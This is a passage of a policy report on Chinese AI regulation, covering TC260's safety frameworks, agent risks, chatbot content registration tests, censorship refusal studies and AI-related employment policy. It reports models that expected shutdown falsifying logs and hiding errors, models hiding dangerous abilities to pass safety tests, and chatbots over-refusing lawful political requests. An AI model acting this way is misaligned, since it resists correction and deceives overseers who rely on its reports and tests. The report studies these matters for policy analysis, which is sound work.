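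The framework concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on safety testing. This is a serious admission because Chinese regulators rely heavily on tests, which a model could pass by hiding a dangerous ability.

Researchers in China have seen similar behaviour. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes an experiment in which the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile put ten leading models in situations where only a malicious act would complete the task. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and models that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors. Better reasoning did not reduce the misconduct, although the models did it more openly. The situations were designed to tempt the models, so the rates are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Still, the experiment means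 Beijing does not have to rely on foreign companies for evidence of the problem.

TC260 still calls the promotion of AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). In the same sentence, it asks for research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks. It also calls for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision and make mistakes without the usual penalties, and for prompt action against risks to "human survival and development". The equivalent list in version 1.0 did not include that phrase and named only national security, the public interest and individual rights.

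These views are consistent for someone who believes that close monitoring will catch trouble in time. Self-improving AI challenges that belief most, because the officials watching it might have very little time to react. The drafters respond to this danger with vigilance and emergency plans, but do not make slower development a principle. That same month, China's foreign ministry was blunter, dismissing as "fearmongering" a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the American lab Anthropic, that the world coordinate the pace of frontier AI, according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). An analyst in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies had shaped.

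### Agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. In state broadcaster 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen said that agents were the main reason for the changes in version 3.0. He said that large models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks since late 2025, and that an agent's online actions can now have effects in the physical world.

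The framework divides the dangers of agents into four groups. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, or an attacker may steal its identity. It may misunderstand its goal or plan badly. The tools it uses may be compromised, and someone may tamper with its memory. The appendix on managing these risks is nine pages long in the Chinese text, compared with three for the appendix on grading risk. The framework puts robots and other machines that AI controls in a separate category, and warns of injuries and of one machine's failure spreading to a whole fleet.

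Chinese cybersecurity authorities had issued several warnings about agents earlier in 2026, after an agent called OpenClaw attracted wide attention. In the spring TC260 followed with a 90-page report. According to Concordia AI, it covers 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. These would cover security testing, connections between agents, groups of cooperating agents and the classification of agent applications. A basic security framework is likely to come first. The industry ministry, MIIT, is working on the same problem. In March it asked for comments on 121 planned industry standards, according to a headline listed beside 每日经济新闻's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026). They include safety requirements for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

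The TC260 report is mostly about leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. Concordia AI sees some concern about loss of control in the report's proposals to limit agents' autonomy and let people intervene. The same precautions often protect against both security failures and loss of control. For example, an agent without permission to change its own shutdown script cannot disable it, whether the attempt originates with a hacker or with the model itself. China's agent standards could therefore reduce a catastrophic risk even if their drafters were trying to prevent the theft of customer data.

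### How the drafters grade risk

Version 2.0 introduced a method of grading risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Higher risks should be met with stronger countermeasures. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, an account by SESEC, a European standards project in China, lists the grading method as one of two main changes.

For example, suppose a railway company has a simple chatbot that answers ticket questions for 80 million passengers, while a virology laboratory has an advanced agent that plans experiments and sends instructions to the lab's machines, but only 12 scientists use it. Suppose also that a regulator scores each factor from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and adds the scores, although TC260 does not prescribe this method.

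| System | Intelligence | Use | Scale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket chatbot | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Virology agent | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The virology agent scores as the riskier system, which seems right. But if scale counts twice, both systems score 8, and if it counts three times, the chatbot scores 11 and the agent 9. A regulator who mainly worries about public opinion has reason to give scale a large weight, and one who worries about pathogens should give it very little. The weights would therefore reflect what a regulator fears, and Sheehan and Singer report that the drafters leave regulators in each sector to adapt the method. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help turn it into a formal standard.

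The method also suits finished products better than new models. A lab that has just trained a model can measure its capability, but the model has no users yet and perhaps no settled use, so two of the three factors cannot be assessed. An official who wanted to stop a dangerous model at that stage would need another test, such as the computing power used to train it or its measured ability to help with weapons.

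### From advice to enforceable duty

The framework is not legally binding, but Wen compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and said that firms should therefore meet it before anyone checks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates.

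Some of the advice does become law, as with the labelling of AI-generated content. Version 1.0 called for standards on explicit labels, which people can see, and implicit ones, which software can read in a file. Within days the CAC published draft labelling rules. In January 2025 TC260 drew up a plan of the standards needed to put the framework into practice. In March the CAC and three other agencies issued the final rules alongside a mandatory national standard. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, about a year after version 1.0, and a service that leaves off the labels now breaks a binding rule.

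The CAC's draft labelling rules followed the framework so quickly that officials must have been working on them before it came out. The framework therefore probably did not cause the rules. It announced something the regulator already wanted, which is a reason to read its later versions as hints of rules that may follow.

Other items have moved more slowly. The 2024 framework also called for emergency plans and drills. A year later TC260 issued its guidelines on AI incidents, which remain voluntary and don't cover loss of control. In January 2026 the committee circulated a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI. Alibaba's cloud business and ByteDance's Volcano Engine helped draft it, so the frontier labs take part at this stage too.

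Testing is the least finished part of the system. Chinese authorities, including MIIT, only began building their benchmark for data leaks, false answers and similar problems in July 2026. In September, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Spot checks could eventually give officials access to the labs, but the extent of that access would depend on whether the checks covered models that are not yet on sale.

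The labelling rules may have come quickly because Beijing puts control of information first, but a simpler explanation is that labels are easier to check. An inspector can see at a glance whether a video has a label. There is no agreed test for whether a model would resist its operators, and version 3.0 recognises that some models cheat on existing tests. Even a government deeply worried about loss of control would find it easier to regulate labels first.

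### Power over training and release

TC260 came closest to giving the state a role in training in version 1.0 of its framework. It proposed that China register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", as well as those used in particular industries, and require safeguards from design and development onwards. A threshold based on capacity, unlike one based on user numbers, fits a fear of catastrophe. But TC260 gave no figure, named no agency to keep the register and did not say that officials could reject a system. China's existing registration procedure covers services offered to the public, regardless of the computing power used to build them.

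In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued binding measures on AI ethics, which go further than the frameworks in one respect. According to Concordia AI, the measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed that qualification.

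This check comes before a project begins, when a lab can still decide not to train a model. For now, the lab can have either its own committee or an outside service centre do the first review. A centre may also do the expert review if it did not do the first one. Officials could turn this into something close to a licence for training if they classed the largest training runs as high-risk and chose the experts themselves. However, the measures concern ethics in general, and their existence does not show that anyone in government intends to use them against catastrophic risk.

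The framework's concept of *anquan* also extends to rivalry with the United States. Versions 1.0 and 3.0 list foreign export controls as an AI safety risk because they can cut off China's supply of chips and software. The remedies proposed in 2024 included jointly developing AI chips and software and diversifying suppliers.

Other official bodies have given extreme dangers uneven attention. China's arms control white paper mentioned the risk of combining AI with dual-use chemicals but did not cover other AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The newsletter also describes a report in which researchers at a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of AGI but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. They also tested coding models and found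 that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

By 10 September 2026 the CAC had also drawn attention to two of the more extreme risks, loss of control and the dangers of combining AI with biology, according to Concordia AI. TC260 had been writing about both since 2024, but its frameworks are not binding. A warning from the CAC matters more because the CAC can issue binding rules.

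So far neither the warnings nor the frameworks have given the state power over training or release on grounds of catastrophic risk. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that before the spring of 2026, AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but officials had not made up their minds about it. The frameworks fit that description well, since they show that people close to the regulator understand the extreme risks in some detail but still expect companies to deal with them.

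That expectation depends partly on timing. The think tank ranked loss of control low because it seemed far off, but version 3.0 states that AI is already speeding up its own development. If senior officials come to agree, they will lose their main reason for leaving the problem near the bottom of the list.

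## How do content rules already give the state a hold over AI labs?

A Chinese company has to test what its model will and will not write before it can register a chatbot for public use. Companies face no comparable procedure for the extreme dangers described in TC260's frameworks. If Beijing wanted to check models for dangerous capabilities before release, the content rules would be the obvious place to start.

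### Why a chatbot is hard to censor

Chinese censorship developed around material that stays where it was published. Officials can block a foreign website, and a social media company can delete a post and search for copies. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how companies monitor and remove what appears on their platforms, while the CAC monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down.

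A chatbot writes a new answer to every question, so a censor could list every banned article about a protest and still miss the chatbot's own account of it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point to two further differences from social media. Anyone can notice that a post has vanished, but only the user who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. Restrictions on a chatbot also affect ordinary tasks such as drafting, translating and organising, which social media moderation never affected.

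The party had already faced a milder version of the problem with recommendation algorithms, which gave each user a personal selection of news in place of the officially approved top stories. The CAC responded in 2022 with rules that included a mandatory register of algorithms. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials learned from running the register what information was worth requesting from companies and which interventions were technically feasible. They then reused the register for generative AI.

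China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, but the block didn't cover the chatbots that Chinese companies were building, which now have a huge audience. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that China had more than 700 million generative AI users in June 2026, up 98 million in six months, and that asking questions is their most common use.

### The Interim Measures of 2023

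The CAC's first draft, in April 2023, would have made developers ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, which no developer of a large language model could do. Scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August of that year and requires only "effective measures" to improve the quality of training data.

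Article 4 sets out the banned content. Services must uphold the "core socialist values", the party's list of 12 virtues, which include prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. They must not produce material that incites subversion of the state, harms the country's image or undermines "national unity and social stability". The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Other parts of the article deal with discrimination, intellectual property and privacy, concerns shared by regulators in many countries.

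Article 9 makes a provider responsible for its chatbot's output as the *producer* of that content, as if its staff had written it. This differs from a social network, which mostly carries other people's words. If the provider discovers illegal output, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. It must also report users who use the service for illegal activities.

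The rules also cover training. Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect copyright and get consent for personal information. Article 19 requires them to cooperate with inspections, explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors technical help.

These rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so a lab can train a model, study it and have its own engineers use it without registering anything. Article 17 requires registration only for public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but it plainly covers an ordinary chatbot that discusses the news with the public.

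### An invented chatbot applies

A Chinese company that wants to launch a chatbot built on its own model would work from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out in full. The standard has been in force since 1 November 2025. The T marks it as recommended, but one of its stated purposes is to support registration, so ignoring it would be risky. Alibaba's cloud business, DeepSeek, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

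The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, seven concern harm to individuals, and two concern inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine.

Lantern's engineers begin with the training data. They must sample each source before collecting from it and exclude it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a label that covers the first 29 risks. They would have to exclude an overseas forum if 70 of 1,000 sampled posts failed, for example. They sample the remaining sources again after collection, then filter everything they collected. The standard's forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also forbade training on information that China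 blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard omits that clause, perhaps because so much useful text is on blocked sites.

Next the company builds its testing materials. It needs a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. There is no minimum for copyright or privacy. It also needs at least 2,000 test questions meant to draw out bad answers, covering all 31 risks.

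Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. Lantern should refuse the questions in one and answer those in the other, which must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A timid developer therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all questions about Chinese politics. The drafters want the chatbot to discuss the political system and give acceptable answers.

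The company then samples its data and questions and marks the results:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% clean | 160 |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of all data | 98% clean | 2 in 100 |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 |
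| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |

People and software each run the check on risky questions. Most of these figures also appear in the 2024 document. The main text of the 2025 standard requires the 90% mark for answers, while the other pass marks are in an appendix of reference methods.

Lantern's owners can do the assessment themselves or, under the 2024 document, hire an outside firm. That document also requires at least three people to sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal side. By signing, these executives vouch for the model's behaviour, which gives them a personal reason to be cautious.

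The application goes through the local CAC office to the national one. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised CAC teams that audited Chinese models, focusing on the models' answers to politically sensitive questions. The procedure works much like approval when officials test a product before listing it and the company may not launch it until it is listed. However, its Chinese name, *bei'an* (备案), means filing something for the record, and the Interim Measures do not list grounds on which officials may turn a company down.

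If the Chengdu company had built Lantern on DeepSeek's registered model through an API, it could have used a lighter procedure at the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed full registration and 955 applications had completed the local version by 31 October 2026. A year earlier the totals were 611 and 306, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia. The CAC added 133 services to the full list in September and October 2026.

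### After the launch

Once Lantern is on the market, it must display the name of its model and its registration number. The company must monitor what users type, employ enough people to do so, and suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. In 2024 TC260 set the threshold for suspension at three forbidden entries in a row or five in a day. The current standard lets the company choose the number but requires it to announce the rule. After an important update, the company must reassess the model in-house.

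Lantern's output also has to carry the visible and hidden labels that China has required since September 2025. The visible label must remain when a user exports the text or picture. The hidden one must give the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. These details can help an investigator trace a fake video back to the service that made it, whether the video is fraud or satire.

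In September 2026, the CAC published a list of ten cases, carried by Xinhuanet, that included two on generative AI. A company in Sichuan ran a WeChat mini program that offered AI conversation and image generation. It had no visible or hidden labels and no security assessment, and regulators ordered it offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to several large models, also without an assessment. Regulators warned the company, ordered it to correct the problem and told it to deal severely with the staff responsible.

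In both cases the CAC cited a "content safety risk" (内容安全风险) and acted against the company for skipping the procedure, without accusing it of producing any particular forbidden text. These were small operators, so the cases are weak evidence of how the CAC would treat Alibaba or DeepSeek.

A 2025 campaign affected developers more directly. Between April and July, the CAC pressed companies to fix what it called abuses of AI technology. According to the CAC's own account, which Pan and Xu quote, the model developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and wrote strict rules for collecting web pages, while the security company 360 improved its software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Baichuan's case matters more for state control because a content regulator had changed what a lab trained on.

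CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standards, doubts that companies always follow them, given how quickly they release new models. It sees the standards mainly as a response to the party's fear of objectionable output. The drafters set the highest keyword minimums for political risks and none for trade secrets, which supports that view.

### What the models refuse to do

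Pan and Xu measured the result by asking nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media, and asked each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's 32%, and ChatGLM, from the company now called Z.ai, 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time.

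Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, though two other Chinese models were within the American range.

Weak technology could explain such a gap, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, where the difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller. They also found that ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the Interim Measures took effect. One early model is weak evidence, and they say the study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models also date from 2023.

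Liu and colleagues tested newer models, including four from frontier labs: ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of the English requests when they were set in China, 24.0% when they were set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% when they were set in an invented country. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined when the city was Chinese and recommended official channels.

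The experiment also separated criticism from organising. Older research on Chinese social media found that censors allowed much criticism and concentrated on posts that might bring people together, because rulers can learn from complaints where officials are failing, but crowds can threaten them. The models showed a similar pattern, refusing 59.7% of requests to mobilise people and 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even for campaigns in support of the government, the refusal rate rose from 23.6% for opinions to 53.7% for mobilisation.

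That looks much more like a fear of unrest than a general dislike of awkward questions. But the models also refused 42% of requests for plain criticism of a government that involved no organising. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked three of the models to classify such requests, the models correctly labelled 95.2% as non-mobilising. One plausible explanation is that developers block too much because the regulator may punish a forbidden answer far more harshly than a needless refusal. If so, the models censor less precisely than the party's social media censors did, and the party loses some of the complaints it might have wanted to hear.

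In the experiment, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries was much smaller in Chinese than in English, partly because the models answering in Chinese more often dodged a question than refused it outright. Dodges made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The American models also refused 22.9% of requests about China, compared with 0% of those about the foreign democracy. Chinese regulators cannot have ordered that, so some of the caution probably comes from elsewhere, such as a developer's worry about exposing a user to arrest.

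### Training or filters?

A slanted answer can come from the text a model first learned from, later training in how to respond, or a filter on the company's servers that checks questions and answers. Regulators can influence all three, but each gives the state a different kind of control.

Training text affects even models that no Chinese official has examined. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. This is probably because much of the Chinese text available for training comes from state media or the censored internet. Pan and Xu checked whether this could explain their own results. They found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American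 developers.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan, found that sensitive questions to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max sometimes produced only an error code. The company's servers had apparently blocked these questions before they reached the model. Someone running a downloadable model on their own computer would not encounter this kind of filter.

They might still meet censorship, because developers also train it into the weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning DeepSeek's R1 model writes before answering with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case, the reasoning contained more of the sensitive terms than the answer did, so the model had the information and left it out. Smaller models trained on R1's output acquired the same behavior, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language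 Models*.

The later stages of training seem to make a large difference. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3, a general-purpose DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 questions that R1 censors. V3 gave a stock answer praising China to 12.92% of them and refused 0.48%. Using only questions that R1 censors exaggerates the gap, but shared training text can't easily explain such a large difference between two closely related models.

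The national standard helps explain why developers do not rely on filters alone. Its 90% pass mark applies to the model's own output, before any other processing. A company whose raw model gave bad answers to 200 of the 1,000 questions would fail even if its filter caught all of them.

Filters let the state respond quickly, because a company can add names to its keyword list the same day a scandal breaks. Training takes longer, but its effects reach everyone who runs the model's weights, including users abroad, though those users can also undo them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that independent groups have changed R1's political behaviour without retraining it from scratch, and describes its censorship as a "substantial but partly editable component" of what the model learned. A trained refusal to help with a nerve agent would also be partly editable.

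### Could the content gate become a capability gate?

The Chinese government can keep a chatbot off the market because of its answers about the party, and could presumably do the same over its answers about pathogens. Much of what it would need is already in place. Every public chatbot must be checked before launch, and officials and companies are used to testing models at that stage. Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets inspectors ask about training data and algorithms, and Article 21 allows regulators to suspend a service in serious cases.

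The CAC might not need a new law to start tightening control of AI labs. Article 16 of the Measures requires regulators to write rules for generative AI "by type and grade", and the law firm White & Case notes that the Measures do not define any risk categories. Regulators could create a category for the most capable models and require extra tests for them. They could also argue that instructions for a weapon already count as content that endangers national security.

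In its 2024 document, TC260 advised providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test for these dangers, and the drafters dropped the passage when they turned the document into a national standard in 2025. TC260 had by then covered the dangers in a separate, voluntary framework, so the change does not necessarily mean that officials had stopped caring about them. But a company can now meet every requirement for registration without asking whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

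Adding biological weapons to the existing test would not be enough. Suppose the CAC made them the 32nd type of risk, with the usual minimum of 20 questions in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of those questions. A model that answered all ten with excellent instructions would lose one percentage point, and it could lose ten and still pass. The refusal test has the same flaw. A sample of 300 would include about 12 such questions, and a model can pass after answering 15 that it should have refused. Scoring by average suits political content, where one bad answer among hundreds is an embarrassment, but a single useful answer about pathogens might lead to disaster.

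The CAC could fix that with a separate pass mark for weapons. Testing capability would be harder, because the current test shows whether a model's answers are acceptable, not what the model can do when it answers as fully as it can. Testers would need a version of the model without its refusals, tools for it to use, and specialists who can judge whether its advice would help a novice more than a search engine would. Companies also now write their own question banks and mark their own answers. A CAC official can check a political answer by typing in a question, but cannot check a laboratory protocol that way.

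China's state laboratories and universities could probably supply enough specialists if only the flagship models of the six frontier labs needed the full examination. Running weeks of expert tests on every new service would be impossible, since the list grows by two a day, but most of these services are not frontier models. The CAC would have to share the work with agencies that understand biology and cyberattacks, and it might not welcome their involvement.

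The more serious gap is that the rules cover services offered to the public, and a lab that publishes a model's weights has not necessarily offered one. Chinese rules have also so far treated open-source release leniently. The national standard does cover models that run on a phone, as three of the services registered in September and October 2026 do. It requires a security module that checks output against a keyword list, keeps logs and can upload them when the phone is online. That works when a company controls the product, but someone who downloads only the weights gets no such module, and no regulator can make them install one. To control downloads, officials would have to require labs to get approval before releasing weights.

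The content rules give the state even less hold over unreleased models. Under Article 2, a lab may use its most powerful system internally for as long as it likes. This exemption barely weakens the party's control over political content, since a model that only engineers talk to cannot stir up the public. But it also leaves out some of the moments when catastrophic risk is highest. Thieves could steal the weights before launch, and a system could resist its operators while it is still writing code for the lab that built it.

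Officials may have some informal influence even over unreleased models. Every lab that wants to sell to the Chinese public needs to keep its place on the CAC's list, so if the CAC asked to see an unreleased model, an executive would think hard before refusing. But officials can only ask about a model they know exists, and the content rules don't require a lab to tell them.

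## How do fears of unrest and of rival power shape control of technology firms?

Beijing uses content rules to try to stop chatbots from writing things the party dislikes. China's leaders also worry that AI will put people out of work or make them emotionally dependent on software, and that a private company could gain enough money, data and public loyalty to rival the party. They have already acted on these worries, nearly always by regulating or punishing companies and rarely by taking a stake in them.

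### Where AI stands in the party's idea of security

Xi Jinping introduced "holistic national security" (总体国家安全观) in April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a party body he chairs. He extended national security beyond armies and spies to cover 11 fields, including the economy, culture and the environment. Official lists have since grown to about 20 fields and now include AI as a separate field, along with food, data, nuclear materials and the deep sea.

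The National Security Law of 2015 ranks the fields of security. The people's security is the "purpose" of national security work, political security (party rule) is its "root", and economic security is its foundation. Military, cultural and social security support these. On paper, the people and the party both come first. The party holds that the people are safe only while it governs, so officials cannot easily argue that the people's security conflicts with party rule.

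Under this doctrine, AI is both a field to protect and a possible source of trouble in other fields. At a meeting chaired by Xi in May 2023, the commission called for better security governance of online data and AI. It also told officials to prepare for worst-case and extreme scenarios, but did not link that warning specifically to AI.

A doctrine this broad lets officials treat a stolen model, a wave of layoffs or a teenager's attachment to a chatbot as a national security problem. It is a poor guide to when they will act, because they can easily call something a security matter when there are 20 kinds of security. The order in which the doctrine ranks them is more informative. If a policy would help growth but endanger party rule, officials know that protecting party rule is supposed to come first. But slow growth can also endanger party rule, which explains much of what has happened to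 China's technology companies since 2020.

### Jobs

In *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), its employment plan for 2026 to 2030, the State Council described jobs as a matter of the country's "lasting peace and stability" (长治久安) and made avoiding large-scale unemployment a minimum requirement. China's leaders had a recent reason to connect jobs with political order. In late 2022, crowds in several cities protested against pandemic lockdowns, and the Carnegie Endowment attributes the protests partly to frustration over the worsening economy.

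Young people have the most trouble finding work. In August 2026, the unemployment rate among urban non-students aged 16 to 24 was 18.9%, as Cheng (2026) reports in *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*. That matched the highest rate since the statistics bureau adopted its current method in 2024. The June 2023 peak of 21.3% isn't comparable because it included students. After that peak, the government stopped publishing the series for a time. The rate is high every August because new graduates start looking for work. By October it had fallen to 17.2%, compared with 3.9% for people aged 30 to 59, according to TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026).

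AI's effect on employment is hard to see in these figures. Overall urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in the first ten months of 2026, the same as a year earlier and below the official target of about 5.5%, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, that average would probably have risen. A weak economy could by itself explain the youth unemployment rate. So the government seems to be preparing for job losses it expects more than responding to losses it can measure.

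The Chinese government has prepared quite quickly for job losses from AI. On 10 October 2026 Li Zhong, a vice minister of human resources and social security, announced an initiative to promote employment in response to AI, according to *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). On 23 October the State Council's General Office published guidelines with 18 tasks. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes them as a shift from responding to layoffs to limiting them in advance.

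Two of the tasks matter most for state control. In the Chinese text, which 第一财经 published in full, the General Office asks officials to introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and to be careful about the "scope, intensity and pace" of its use in labour-intensive industries. It encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", warning affected workers early and helping them move to other work. In fields where projects already need approval to enter the market, it also asks officials to include an employment risk assessment when they review an AI project that could cause a large shock to jobs. In other fields, officials should assess the risk of such projects as circumstances require.

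On a strict legal reading, these tasks bind nobody. Zhang Ying (2026), in *人工智能就业风险审查*, points out that the General Office did not define a large shock, prescribe a method of assessment or set any penalty. But she considers the assessment the most important part of the document, because officials would carry it out during an existing review and could later turn it into a real hurdle. She advises companies to start keeping records of how their AI projects affect jobs.

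Zhang Ying also uses JD.com as an example of why retraining may not be enough. The online retailer plans to train 700,000 manual workers for other jobs, but it expects robot maintenance to employ only about 10,000 people. Most companies have much less money than JD.com to spend on workers who don't get such jobs.

Courts have gone further than ministries because their rulings bind employers. In Hangzhou, a technology company automated the job of an employee named Zhou and offered him a lower position. When he refused, the company dismissed him, offering him 311,695 yuan (about $46,000). The outcome of the case depended on whether replacement by AI is a "major change in the objective circumstances", which can justify ending a contract under Chinese labour law, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). In an April 2026 statement,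 the city's intermediate court found the dismissal illegal. The court said companies could not unilaterally lay people off or cut their pay because of technological progress, Fortune (2026) reported.

A court in Guangzhou reached the same result for a worker named Wei, who had received 41,000 yuan in severance and won another 35,000. "Employers cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees," the judge wrote, as quoted in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). She added that companies should first offer other work or training.

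The protection has a large gap, however. If AI lets three people do the work of ten, the job still exists, and managers can cite poor performance or reorganisation when dismissing the other seven. Zhang Ying thinks courts will struggle to find such dismissals unlawful. The rulings also don't protect graduates whom companies never hire, and graduates have the highest unemployment of any group.

Chinese economists disagree about how much the state should interfere. In *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025), Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of the country's best-known labour economists, argued that AI might destroy jobs sooner than it creates them, and create fewer, so laws and policies should encourage developers to pursue goals other than replacing workers. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he also recommended better welfare and changes to household registration,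 which ties many public services to a person's home district. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, warned against both exaggerating and avoiding the problem, but also suggested regulating job losses that bring no benefit to society, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

So far, fear of unemployment has led Beijing to restrain the companies that use AI, but not the labs that build it. This makes sense because a bank that replaces its clerks is much easier to supervise than a general-purpose model that could replace clerks anywhere. TC260's safety frameworks mention falling demand for labour but do not recommend that labs build less capable models because of it. The government also still wants AI to spread. More than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan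 had adopted it by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), and under the October guidelines the government is counting on AI to create new occupations and support small businesses.

Cai's proposal would involve the state more in the labs' decisions, since someone would have to tell developers what to aim for. The General Office wants the "dividends" of AI to help protect jobs and living standards, but does not explain how. If a few labs earned most of the profits while millions lost their wages, the government might also want a larger share of those profits through taxes or shareholdings. It could collect that share and still let the labs decide what to train.

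### Artificial friends

An AI companion is a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or relative and keeps up the relationship over time. Roeingh (2026) reports in *Love, Simulated* that the Chinese market for them was worth about 50 billion yuan in 2025 and that around 65% of users were aged 18 to 24. In a survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% showed signs of dependence on AI. Older people use companions too. The family of an 84-year-old woman in Hubei province found that she was spending ten hours a day with an AI character and writing it love letters.

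The CAC issued a draft rule on human-like AI interactive services in December 2025 and the final version on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. The economic planning commission, MIIT, the market regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also signed the final rule, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Its stated aims include protecting national security, the public interest and users' rights, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026).

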